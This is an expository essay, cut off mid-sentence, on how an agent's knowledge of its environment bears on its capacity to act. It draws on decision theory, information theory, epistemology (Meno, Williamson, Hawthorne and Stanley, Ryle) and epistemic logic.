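# How knowledge of its environment relates to an agent's capacity to act

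## What the question is and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program, and its environment is everything those actions affect or depend on. What an agent can achieve depends partly on its strength and tools and partly on what it knows about its environment. Philosophers have studied the role of this knowledge in their work on ability and know-how. Logicians and computer scientists began studying it because they wanted to write programs that plan. Control theorists and machine learning researchers have asked whether an agent that performs well must contain a model of its environment. All of them start from the fact that an agent can adjust its actions to a difference in its environment only if it can detect that difference.

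For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor that ends in two identical doors. One leads out, and the other locks the agent in permanently if tried, so the agent has only one try. It is strong enough to open either door, but nothing indicates which one leads out, and each is equally likely to. However the agent chooses, its chance of escaping is one half. If someone truthfully tells it which door leads out, it can escape for certain, although neither its body nor the doors have changed.

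The example is a simplified variant of the "tiger problem", which the manual for the software package *pomdp* credits to Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994). In that problem, a tiger waits behind one of two closed doors. In the version Sutton and Barto present to students in *Partial Observability*, a large reward lies behind the other door, and the agent can accept a small penalty to listen before opening a door. If it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

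### Three senses of "can"

Whether the agent in the corridor can escape depends on what "can" means. Two actions are available to the agent, meaning that its body permits it to open either the left door or the right one. One of these actions would get it out, so in a sense it can escape. But it has no way of telling which one, so it would be misleading to say without qualification that it can escape.

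Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows and develops an example in which Maisy stands before a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number as easily as any other, and dialling it would open the safe, but she does not know the combination. Schwarz writes that what she lacks is "neither skill nor opportunity, but plain old information". In Schwarz's terms, Maisy can open the safe *effectively* but not *transparently*. An agent can do something effectively if some intention open to it would cause it to do that thing. To be able to do it transparently, the agent must also know that this intention would make it do the thing (provided the thing is under its control at all).

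Schwarz uses an example about obligation to argue for separating the two abilities. Suppose that opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, with no downside. If effective ability were enough for obligation, Maisy would have a duty to open the safe, since she has that ability and nothing else she could do is as good. He thinks she has no such duty. One could reply that she has the duty but is excused for failing to fulfill it, but that duty would not help her decide what to do.

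Philosophers disagree about which part of the definition of ability ignorance affects. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, hold that a person can do a thing if she would do it by trying some action that is practically available to her. Whether an action is practically available depends partly on whether she knows that it is a way of doing the thing. Schwarz instead restricts what counts as doing the thing, which excludes opening the safe by accident. The choice makes little difference in the corridor case, because both accounts allow a reading on which ignorance alone removes the ability.

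Computer scientists met the same ambiguity early. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) modeled the world as a system of connected automata, machines that pass signals to one another. In their model, an automaton can achieve a goal if, when its output lines are cut, some sequence of signals fed in at the cut would bring the goal about. By this test the agent in the corridor can escape. But McCarthy and Hayes noticed that the answer depends on where the lines are cut. If the cut is at the joints, a person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint motions would do it. If it is at the nerves that lead to the muscles, he can't jump over the building but can still ride a unicycle, whether or not he has learned how. If it is between an imagined organ of will and the part of the brain that stores facts, he can't dial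 the President's secret telephone number, although he can dial the same string of digits. McCarthy and Hayes advised against looking for a single best notion of "can".

They also listed what "can" might mean for a computer program. It might mean only that some subroutine would achieve the goal, whether or not the program has any record of it. It might mean that the information in the program's memory implies that the subroutine would work, by a proof the program could check. Or it might mean that the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure would find the subroutine. A program can hold information that implies a subroutine would work and still never find it. Similarly, a sign in the corridor doesn't help an agent that must choose tonight if the sign is in a cipher that takes a week to break. Transparent ability therefore requires computation as well as information.

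An agent can succeed by a lucky guess, and whether it then counts as able depends on the sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a "simple" sense, in which anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it, and an "intentional" sense, which requires some control. It also reports Jaster's proposal that an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to. How high the proportion must be remains open, but it is easy to work with, and much of the mathematics treats capacity as a probability of success over a range of situations. In the corridor example, that probability is 1/2 without information and 1 with it.

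### States, observations and policies

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a current version of the standard notation. At time t, the environment is in a *state* s(t), and the agent receives an *observation* o(t) and takes an *action* a(t). The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent's *history* h(t) is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A *goal* g specifies the desired outcome, and a *policy* π maps the history and the goal to an action, or to a probability for each action.

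*Partial observability* means that observations do not reveal the full state. In the corridor, the state is L or R, depending on which door leads out, but the agent observes the same thing in both states, two doors that look alike.

Few agents keep their whole history. An agent's choice depends on its internal state, m, which is whatever it has retained that can affect what it does next. Because of memory, m can differ even when the agent's view is the same. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three are blank and look the same. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would move off the end of the row stays put. The agent starts with equal probability on each blank square. It moves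 east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for squares one, two and four are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has seen only blank squares, yet it now has good reason to turn back west. An agent without memory would have to do the same thing on this square as it did on the last one. Kaelbling and colleagues call such a set of probabilities a *belief state*, and they show that, properly computed, it holds everything in the agent's past that bears on the current state of the environment.

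*Regret* measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable performance. If the best success probability is V* and the agent's own is V, regret as a fraction of V* is 1 − V/V*. The uninformed agent in the corridor has a regret of one half compared with an agent that can see which door leads out, but zero compared with the best policy for an agent that sees only two identical doors, because no such policy does better than guessing. A claim about regret therefore means little unless it specifies which policies the agent is compared with.

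### The same action in indistinguishable situations

Two situations are *indistinguishable* to an agent when its internal state is the same in both. Since a policy is a function of the internal state, the agent must act the same way in both. Most results on knowledge and action depend on this observation, which is nearly a tautology.

In the corridor, there are four ways of assigning a door to each state: always left, always right, the correct door in each state, and the wrong door in each state. An agent that cannot tell L from R has only "always left" and "always right", and each succeeds in exactly one of the two states. A plan that always works exists, but the agent cannot follow it because nothing inside the agent varies with the state. A reader commenting on the online essay *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* recommends thinking of ignorance as a constraint on choice, like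 a budget. A medieval smith who cannot distinguish two compositions of iron must treat them alike, and a paper whose marks vary with the composition lets him treat them differently. Logicians call a strategy that respects this constraint *uniform*, which *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) defines as prescribing the same action wherever the agent's observation is the same.

Acting randomly loosens the constraint only slightly, because the agent must still have the same probabilities of action in indistinguishable situations, though its actions may differ. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that randomness helps a robot without memory, which might otherwise circle forever among corridors that look alike. Randomness does not help at the two doors. If the agent opens the left door with probability q, it escapes with probability q in state L and 1 − q in state R, so the average over the two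 states is one half for every q.

Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, draws a stronger conclusion for strict requirements. If a fact must hold whenever an agent performs some action, then the agent must know that fact whenever it performs the action. Otherwise the fact would be false in some situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and the agent could break the requirement by acting there too. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers in credit. When its line to the bank is down, it must refuse even Alice, who has plenty of money. Likewise, an agent under an absolute ban on opening the wrong door must wait until it learns which door that is, even though half of its guesses would be harmless.

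Telling situations apart does not by itself produce different actions. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course. The go-kart saves every sensor reading to a hard drive as it goes, but its steering does not use this detailed record of the track.

### Measuring information

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain the value of a variable is. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x),

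H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If the two doors are equally likely to be the way out, the entropy is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the left door were the way out with probability 0.85, the entropy would be about 0.61 bits, and if the left door were certain to be the way out, the entropy would be zero.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

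I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. A truthful "left" or "right" carries one bit about the doors. Now let the agent listen, as in the tiger problem, and pick up the right answer with probability 0.85. One listen leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty on average and so supplies about 0.39.

This report distinguishes information, belief and knowledge. *Information*, in the sense just defined, is a statistical relation between two things, and the go-kart's hard drive has a lot of it. A *belief* is what an agent takes to be true, or how probable the agent takes something to be. Beliefs can be false, so an agent may confidently open the wrong door. An agent can have *knowledge* only of what is true. In the sense used by Moses and other computer scientists, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation the agent cannot distinguish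 from the actual one, and a ten-line program can meet that condition. Philosophers usually ask for more, and they dispute whether acting well requires knowledge or only true belief.

A *world model* is a representation from which one can predict how the environment will change, including in response to actions. Usage varies widely. Zhu's broader definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making, and Zhu notes that some would find an implicit world model even in a policy. The narrower sense is more useful for asking whether a competent agent must have a world model. It also separates ignorance of how the environment works from ignorance of its current state. For example, an agent may have a perfect model of how both doors work without knowing which one leads out.

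### Two directions

For the corridor, Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives the minimum knowledge an agent needs for a given chance of escape. An agent that escapes with probability p, where p is at least one half, must have at least 1 − h(p) bits of information about the doors, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. It therefore needs one full bit to escape every time, and about 0.39 bits, the amount one listen provides, to escape 85 per cent of the time.

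Another question is how much capacity a given amount of knowledge confers, and the number of bits does much less to answer it. Suppose the agent listens twice, with independent errors, and so has about 0.60 bits, half as much again as after one listen. When the two results agree, which happens 74.5 per cent of the time, it can be 97 per cent sure of the door. When they conflict, it has to guess. Overall it still escapes 85 per cent of the time, the same as after one listen. If it had got the same 0.60 bits from a single, more reliable listen, it would have escaped about 92 per cent of the time. An agent that stores both results but never consults them escapes half the time.

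## Whether acting well takes knowledge, true belief or skill

If the agent in the corridor opens the left door because it correctly believes that door leads out, it escapes, whether the belief came from a reliable informant or a dream. It is therefore unclear what knowledge, in the demanding sense philosophers use, gives an agent that true belief does not. It is also unclear whether a skilled agent's advantage lies in the facts it knows, since a person can read a whole manual on swimming and still be unable to swim.

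### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (in Lamb's translation of 1924), Socrates imagines two guides to the town of Larissa, one who knows the way and one who has never been there but has a true opinion about which road it is. Socrates claims that the second guide will lead people there just as well. Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the right way, while a man with a true opinion will only sometimes do so. Socrates answers that someone who always has a true opinion will always be right, for as long as he has it. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than true opinion. Philosophers now call this question the Meno problem.

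Socrates solves the problem by comparing true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor, which ran away unless their owner tied them up. In the passage Haslanger gives her students in *Text Analysis Presentation*, he says that true beliefs do only good while they stay, but soon escape from a man's mind unless he ties them down with "an account of the reason why". Then they become knowledge and remain. The advantage Socrates claims for knowledge therefore shows only over time. The two guides do equally well at a single fork in the road, but if a stranger on a long journey insists that Larissa lies in the other direction, the guide who knows the way is more likely to keep going.

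Plato later has Socrates say that only true opinion and knowledge guide people rightly, because what happens by chance does not happen through human guidance. By this standard, an agent that escapes by opening a door at random has not guided itself out. But someone can also acquire a true opinion by luck and then act on it, and the modern debate is largely about such people.

One proposal defines knowledge as true belief that comes from a reliable process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes an objection, raised by Linda Zagzebski and others, that a reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true, much as a good cup of coffee tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. The objection is less serious for action, because an agent that has to choose at many forks needs many true beliefs, and a reliable source will probably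 supply the next one too.

An older definition is that knowledge is *justified true belief*, meaning that a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and she has good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, and philosophers call any case built on the same pattern a Gettier case. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, gives one about a train. A woman who must meet her partner for lunch at one o'clock checks the timetable online and sees an express at 12.20. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced all the current timetables with last season's. Luckily, both list an express at 12.20, so she gets to lunch on time. She has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows about the train, because she is right only by accident.

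### The burglar

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson develops something close to Socrates' answer into a claim about what causes people to act. *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* (Logins 2021) quotes and defends his main example. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, despite the risk of being discovered. Williamson asks what about the situation when the burglar entered led him to do this. A reasonable answer is that he knew there was a diamond in the house. A worse answer is that he had a true belief that there was one. He might have believed it only because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it was in a drawer. He would then probably have looked under the bed, found nothing and gone home.

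The claim concerns probabilities. Let A be the event that the burglar searches all night, K the condition that he knows about the diamond when he enters, and T the condition that he believes in it truly without knowing. Williamson holds that, given suitable background conditions,

Pr(A | K) > Pr(A | T).

The difference comes from how often burglars keep their belief, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a burglar who keeps his belief through the night stays with probability 0.9, and one who loses it stays with probability 0.1. Suppose also that burglars who know always keep their belief, while half of those with merely true belief lose it. Then Pr(A | K) is 0.9 and Pr(A | T) is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

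Williamson admits that he cannot prove knowledge indispensable, because there are infinitely many conditions one might put in its place. He suggests instead that, for any proposed substitute that differs from knowledge, one should be able to alter the story so that the difference affects how long the burglar stays. McGlynn (2008) discusses the proposal that the burglar needs only a true belief that does not depend on any false step. Here too, one can construct a case in which the burglar's belief meets the condition but is not knowledge.

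Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, propose a more robust substitute, a true belief that will survive scrutiny. In the invented numbers, the half of the T burglars who keep their belief stay with probability 0.9, the same as the burglars who know. Magnus and Cohen add that knowledge at the start does not guarantee persistence either, because someone may know a thing on arrival and then forget it or reason himself out of it.

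Logins replies that "will survive scrutiny" is ambiguous. It could mean that the believer is stubborn, but many burglars who have the relevant knowledge are not stubborn. It could also mean that the belief will hold up whatever further inquiry brings, but Logins suspects that such a belief is simply knowledge. The case of the woman with the hacked timetable gives some reason to doubt this. Her belief about the 12.20 is not knowledge, but it would survive a check of the current timetable or the station's departure board, so it seems durable in the way that matters for her journey.

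Another rival explanation is that the burglar stays simply because he has a high *credence*, well supported by evidence, that there is a diamond in the house. Credence is a person's degree of confidence in something, measured from 0 to 1. As it stands, this explanation fails, because two burglars can start with the same credence, both with good evidence, and lose confidence at different rates as they search. Suppose both enter with a credence of 0.95 that the house contains a diamond, which is in a drawer in the last of ten rooms. One burglar spreads his credence evenly over the ten rooms. After he has searched five and found nothing, his credence that there is a diamond in the house is still 0.475/0.525, or about 0.90. The other has had a tip from a usually reliable friend, and puts 0.90 on the space under the bed and 0.05 on the rest of the house. After he has looked under the bed, his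 credence falls to 0.05/0.10, or one half.

But the example also shows how to repair the explanation. The two burglars distribute their confidence differently, and we can work out who will still be searching at dawn from their full distributions and the diamond's location, without mentioning knowledge. Williamson could reasonably reply that nobody has access to a burglar's full distribution, and that "he knew" is a short and fairly accurate substitute for it. Knowledge would then be a very useful summary for the person explaining the action, but not an extra cause of it.

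Bernard Molyneux, whose argument Logins reports, gives a further reason for caution. If someone had removed the diamond just before the burglar arrived, the burglar would still have searched all night, although he could not have known that the diamond was there. Logins answers that knowledge can explain some such searches without explaining all of them. This is true, but a single explanation that covers both cases is appealing, and Jens Kipper argues for one in terms of a belief that the burglar keeps all night. Logins objects that a state can be present throughout an action without causing it, since he digests his lunch throughout his afternoon walks around the office. This is a good objection to relying on correlation alone. It has less force against an explanation based on the burglar's distribution of credences, which he already has when he enters and which helps determine what he does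 after each empty room.

### Knowledge as a standard for reasons

People also judge actions by what the agent knew. *Knowledge and Action* (Hawthorne and Stanley, 2008) starts from everyday examples of such criticism. Acting on a hunch, Hannah leads Sarah down the wrong street to find a restaurant, and Sarah complains that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way because she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if the needle turns out to be clean.

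Hawthorne and Stanley's main example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket owner one cent for his ticket. The owner reasons that he will lose, so the ticket will bring him nothing, while selling it will bring him a cent, so he ought to sell. This reasoning is absurd, since his chance at the first prize alone makes the ticket worth 50 cents on average. Yet his premise that he will lose is almost certainly true. Hawthorne and Stanley think the reasoning is bad because he does not know that he will lose.

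Hawthorne and Stanley's Reason-Knowledge Principle applies to choices that are *p-dependent*, meaning that the best option given that p is true differs from the best option given that p is false. For someone trying to get out, a choice between two doors is p-dependent if p is the proposition that the left door leads out. Under the principle, when a choice is p-dependent, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if one knows p.

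The rule applies to a person's reasons for acting, and people can do the right thing for a bad reason. If a lottery ticket will return two dollars on average and someone offers five for it, the owner should sell, but his reason shouldn't be that the ticket will lose.

The obvious objection is that people often have to act without knowing which option will turn out best. Schwarz argues that all they can reasonably do then is consider the evidence and choose an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly minor downsides. Hawthorne and Stanley agree that such choices are rational, but they describe the reasons differently. A driver who comes to a fork and thinks the restaurant is probably on the left should not reason from "the restaurant is on the left". She may reason from "it is more likely to be on the left", if she knows that, or from the facts that make it likely, such as that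 three of the five people she asked pointed left. Similarly, an agent that has listened once in the corridor may reason from what it heard and from the fact that listening gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time.

The difference between these premises sometimes affects what a person does. Someone who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on his walk, while someone who believes it will rain may cancel the walk. In the corridor, however, the agent opens the same door either way. The principle therefore restricts what the agent may take for granted when working out the best option, but leaves the calculation itself largely to decision theory.

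### The timetable and the surgeon

Brown denies that knowledge is either necessary or sufficient for relying on a proposition. Her case against necessity is the woman with the hacked timetable, who relies on the proposition that there is an express at 12.20 without knowing it. Brown thinks the woman reasons perfectly well. If her partner later heard about the hacker, he would not tell her that she should have left the office earlier.

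Hawthorne and Stanley's reply to such cases is that the woman breaks the rule but has an excellent excuse. They compare her to someone who says something false after checking it carefully. If one should assert only what one knows, that person has broken the rule for assertion, but nobody blames her. Brown answers that this misdescribes the case, because the woman's reasoning seems appropriate and not merely forgivable.

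To support this, Brown describes a man who reads "potatoes" on the list his partner keeps for urgent shopping, then goes to the shop and buys only beer. The family really is out of potatoes, but he didn't know this, because the list was a fake that the children had written for fun. It would be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying that he had only a justified belief. Nor can the case be explained by saying that people may be excused for relying on something they don't know, because his fault is that he failed to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley could still reply that he knew what was on the list and knew that this made a shortage likely, which was reason enough to buy potatoes. But then their rule forbids very little in practice, since a person with good evidence for p will usually know some related fact that supports the same action. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what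 we know?*, also argues that one may treat something as a reason without knowing it to be true.

Hawthorne and Stanley started from everyday criticism, which appeals to knowledge less consistently than their examples suggest. In one, a woman waits five years for a husband missing in a war, reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he returns, he may complain that she should not have remarried without knowing he was dead, and her justified belief does not satisfy him. But Brown points out that people also defend their actions by citing less than knowledge ("the timetable says there's a train") and criticize others for lacking more than knowledge ("you weren't certain there'd be a bus"). She adds that citing a factor does not make it a general requirement. One can defend giving Alison the biggest portion of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon, although a person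 could deserve it for other reasons, and a marathon runner should not get it if someone else at the table is starving. Brown concludes that the standard varies with the situation and is sometimes knowledge, sometimes less and sometimes more.

To show that it can be more, she describes a surgeon who examines a patient with a diseased left kidney in the morning and decides to remove it that afternoon. With the patient already under anaesthetic, the surgeon stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given what would happen if she removed the wrong one.

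Ordinary decision theory can explain why the surgeon should check. Suppose she has probability ε of being wrong, a mistake does harm L, and checking would catch the mistake but takes time worth c. Then she should check whenever εL is greater than c. Since a mistake would destroy a healthy kidney and checking takes only a minute's reading, even a tiny ε is enough. But Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows. If the surgeon knows that it is the left kidney, then ε is zero, and by the same calculation she should not check.

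One response is that the surgeon no longer knows when so much depends on her being right. On this view, called *stakes-sensitivity* here, whether a true belief counts as knowledge depends partly on what the believer has to lose. Stanley defended it in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath have defended a related view. In the standard example, a person is deciding on Friday whether to wait until Saturday to go to the bank. If little depends on it, he may know that the bank will be open on Saturday. If a great deal depends on his getting there before Monday, the same evidence may not be enough for him to know. A review of Fantl and McGrath's *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the principle they argue from: if you know p, then p is "warranted enough to justify you" in any action. So if the surgeon's belief is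 not warranted enough to justify her in cutting, she does not know.

Fantl and McGrath allow a person to know something whose probability is below 1. Hawthorne and Stanley think this goes wrong when a person combines what she knows. Suppose she is 0.9 confident that one law is in force, 0.9 confident that another is, and 0.8 confident that both are. Under each law, she would be fined £10 for an act she is considering. The act may be worth doing if she has to pay one fine but not if she has to pay both. She could then count as knowing of each law that it is in force without knowing that both are, even after putting the two together. Hawthorne and Stanley avoid this by giving everything known probability 1, so they need stakes-sensitivity, or something else, to deal with the surgeon case.

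Brown has several objections to using stakes here. The nurse's remark that the surgeon knows is natural, and it would be odd to call it false. Stanley and others had also used the link between knowledge and action to argue for stakes-sensitivity, so they cannot assume stakes-sensitivity to defend the link. The problem also arises when the stakes are low. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million millionth of a penny if she was, and costs her £3 if she wasn't. She can easily afford to lose £3, but she would be foolish to accept unless her chance of being mistaken were below about three in a million billion.

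Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that a person who takes such a bet may reason correctly and still show a bad habit that would lead to disaster in similar cases where she only seems to know. Brown replies that if such cases could easily arise, the person probably doesn't know in this case either. If they are very rare, the habit is hardly a vice, since everyone who crosses a road when it looks clear has a habit that is very occasionally fatal.

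Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, offers a version that handles Liz's case better. He thinks that long odds, not high stakes as such, destroy knowledge. He says he knows what he had for breakfast but would not bet on it at a billion to one. Liz's bet has extremely long odds, so on this view she stops knowing where she was born while she considers the bet. Many people will find that hard to accept, but the view at least treats small and large bets alike.

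Weatherson also argues that people who double-check, like Brown's surgeon, can properly inquire into what they already know. Sometimes the aim is a *sensitive* belief, one that a person would not hold if it were false. A man who wants to check his excellent coffee scale has to use a different scale, even a somewhat worse one, because reweighing the beans on the same scale would not reveal a fault in it. Sometimes it is also better to follow a simple rule, such as always checking that the door is locked, than to work out each time whether a check is worthwhile. The surgeon may have both reasons. A look at the notes could reveal an error that her memory would only repeat, and surgeons who always look will do better than those who look only when they feel unsure.

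This lets the nurse be right both that the surgeon knows and that she should check. But the surgeon then has to set aside something she knows while she decides what to do, so knowing something no longer guarantees that one may use it as a premise. That conclusion is close to Brown's view.

### Knowing how

Everything so far concerns knowledge of facts, or *knowing that*. A surgeon also has to know *how* to remove a kidney. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing how consists in abilities and dispositions, such as a tendency to notice and correct one's mistakes, rather than in knowing further facts. He was attacking what he called intellectualism, the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering some truth about what to do and then applying it.

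His best-known argument is a regress. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in *Knowing How* (2001), reconstruct it from two premises and the view under attack:

1. Whenever a person does something, she uses her knowledge of how to do it.
2. Whenever a person uses her knowledge of a fact, she contemplates that fact.
3. Knowing how to do something is knowing some fact about it (the intellectualist's claim).

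Suppose a woman ties her shoelaces. By premise 1 she uses her knowledge of how to tie them, and by premise 3 this is knowledge of some fact. By premise 2 she must therefore contemplate that fact. But contemplating a fact is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate it. That is knowledge of another fact, which she must contemplate as well, and so on without end, so she could never tie her shoelaces. Since people do tie their shoelaces, at least one of the three claims is false, and Ryle rejected the intellectualist's claim.

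Stanley and Williamson object to the premises of the regress argument. Premise 1, that doing something requires knowing how to do it, is plausible only for things people do intentionally, since everyone digests food and hardly anyone knows how to. Premise 2, that using knowledge of a fact requires contemplating it, is false if contemplating is something people do intentionally. A man who turns a doorknob and pushes is using his knowledge that doors open this way, but he need not stop to consider it. One can save premise 2 by broadening "contemplate" to cover whatever happens automatically when he draws on the fact. But then contemplating is not an intentional action, so premise 1 does not apply to it and the regress stops at the first step.

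This answer seems right but incomplete. Ryle's argument still works against the view that each intelligent action needs a separate act of reflection before it. Stanley and Williamson avoid the argument only because an agent can use a fact without consulting another fact about how to use it. The agent needs some mechanism for doing this, and storing more facts would not supply one. The go-kart in the last section recorded every sensor reading but had no mechanism for using them to steer.

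In place of Ryle's view, Stanley and Williamson propose that a person knows how to ride a bicycle when she knows, of some way of riding, that *this* is a way for her to ride one, and thinks of it in a practical manner. A beginner who watches a cyclist and correctly thinks "that is a way for me to ride" does not yet know how, because she cannot guide her movements by the thought. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) states the general thesis without qualification, saying that a person who learned to swim learned some facts about swimming and knows how to swim solely in virtue of knowing them. Apart from the practical manner of thinking, the proposal resembles Schwarz's transparent ability, which requires knowing that an intention would bring the thing about, and formal logics of know-how have a similar structure.

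Stanley and Williamson argue, against Ryle, that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A ski instructor who understands a difficult jump in detail and has taught many pupils to do it, but cannot do it herself, still seems to know how to do it. A pianist who loses her arms in an accident also seems to still know how to play. A defender of Ryle could reply that the instructor knows how the jump is done, or how to teach it, which is different from knowing how to do it. This reply is less convincing for the pianist, who has lost only the means of using what she learned.

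In *Knowing How Without Knowing That* (2011), Yuri Cath argues against the view that knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact. In his example, Charlie has no idea how to change a light bulb, so he consults a guide to everyday jobs, finds clear and accurate instructions, and understands them perfectly. The book's disgruntled author had deliberately filled it with wrong instructions, but in this one copy, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that, by coincidence, describes the correct method. Charlie now has a justified true belief that this is a way to change a bulb, but like the woman's belief about the train, it is true by luck and so is not knowledge. Yet Cath argues that Charlie surely knows how to change a light bulb.

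Intellectualists can deny that Charlie knows how to change the bulb. Stanley and Williamson had already discussed a man who learns to fly in a simulator from a malicious instructor who tries to give bad advice but, through incompetence, gives exactly the right advice. They thought there was a good sense in which this man did not know how to fly. People judge such cases differently, and the cases may not settle what "knows how" means, but they make it fairly clear what the capacity to act requires. Charlie can change the bulb because he has a true belief about a method and can turn it into movements, even though he acquired the belief by luck. The instructor in the jump example has the true belief but cannot make the movements.

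Luck could still matter to Charlie later, because if he discovers before his first attempt that the rest of the book is nonsense, he will probably stop trusting the page on light bulbs. Once he has changed a few bulbs, he will have his own evidence that the method works. Practice can therefore help him keep his true belief, a role Socrates gave to an account of the reason why.

### Knowers that are not human

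Most of these arguments are about adults who can give reasons for what they believe. Hawthorne and Stanley consider the objection that animals and small children act sensibly under uncertainty without a concept of chance. They reply that such creatures, if there are any, could act on the facts that make an outcome likely without thinking about likelihood. They do not extend this to every machine whose behavior we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, because they think such predictions do not show that the machine has reasons for acting.

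The philosopher L. A. Paul's framework is meant to include such cases. In her lecture *What Does a Large Language Model Know?* (2024), she asks whether an agent with an artificial mind could know things, using the example of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. She suggests that we can think of such a model as realizing a certain type of mind, with a certain type of knowledge. She then examines how people can infer that this knowledge exists and how it relates to more ordinary human knowledge.

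On this approach, someone can hold that a language model has knowledge without holding that it has the kind Plato's guide gets from walking to Larissa. But then one can infer little about what the model can do from the claim that it has knowledge. A model might give correct directions to Larissa but withdraw them as soon as a user objected, or drive somewhere else when in control of a vehicle. One would have to test how stable its answers are and whether the same information guides its actions. A further question is what makes an internal state carry information about Larissa. Success-based theories of content try to explain this in terms of the actions the state makes successful.

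## The logic of knowing enough to act

Logicians who study action mostly use a simplified notion of knowledge that ignores what distinguishes knowledge from true belief, such as reasons or reliability. With this notion, they can prove what an agent must know before it can carry out a plan.

### Ruling situations out

The notion comes from Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), and Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, sums it up as the elimination of uncertainty. Start with a set of possible situations and a relation ~ that links any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. Write Kp for "the agent knows that p". Then

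Kp is true in situation s if and only if p is true in every situation t such that s ~ t.

The corridor has two situations, L and R, linked by ~. The agent knows that there are two doors, because this is true in both situations. Even in L, it does not know that the left door leads out, because this is false in R.

Under this definition, Kp implies p because every situation is indistinguishable from itself. If two situations are indistinguishable exactly when the agent's internal state is the same in both, then an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p, and an agent that does not know p knows that it does not. Hintikka did not require the last rule, and it describes people poorly. A man who is wrongly sure that his keys are in the drawer does not know that they are there, but he does not know that he does not know. The definition cannot represent his false belief, since it covers only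 what his internal state rules out.

Another consequence is that if an agent knows p and knows that p implies q, it also knows q, because q is true wherever p and the implication are both true. The agent also knows every logical truth. Philosophers call this idealization *logical omniscience*. An agent that has memorized the product of two very large primes knows, in this sense, what the primes are, even though it might need centuries to find them.

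Assuming logical omniscience, that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, does little to weaken a proof that an agent lacks an ability. If an agent that draws every possible conclusion from its information does not know which door leads out, no real agent with the same information does either. The assumption matters much more in a proof that an agent knows enough to act, because a real agent may not be able to work out what follows from its information.

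### Which door

The agent in the corridor knows that some door leads out, but there is no door that it knows leads out. If Out(x) means that door x leads out, the two claims are

K∃x Out(x) and ∃x K Out(x).

"Some door leads out" is true in both L and R, so K∃x Out(x) is true. For ∃x K Out(x) to be true, one particular door would have to lead out in both situations. The left door doesn't lead out in R, and the right door doesn't lead out in L, so ∃x K Out(x) is false. If someone truthfully tells the agent that the left door leads out, the agent can rule out R, and both formulas are then true.

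In *Together We Know How to Achieve*, Naumov and Tao (2018) describe a traveler at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. She knows that she can reach prosperity, but not which road to take. They then change the example so that the left road leads to prosperity in both of the situations she cannot tell apart. She still does not know which situation she is in, but she now knows how to reach prosperity. An agent loses an ability through ignorance only when the situations it cannot tell apart require different actions.

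If any description could take the place of x in the formula ∃x K Out(x), the agent would know of a door that it leads out without having learned anything, because it trivially knows that *the door that leads out* leads out. Similarly, someone who asks who gave the first speech learns nothing from the answer "the first speaker". Wang reports that Hintikka blocked the inference by requiring that the agent also know which thing the description refers to.

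### Plans that begin by finding out

Robert Moore applied this distinction to planning in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985). For a plan with a single action, his condition is roughly that an agent can achieve a goal G if

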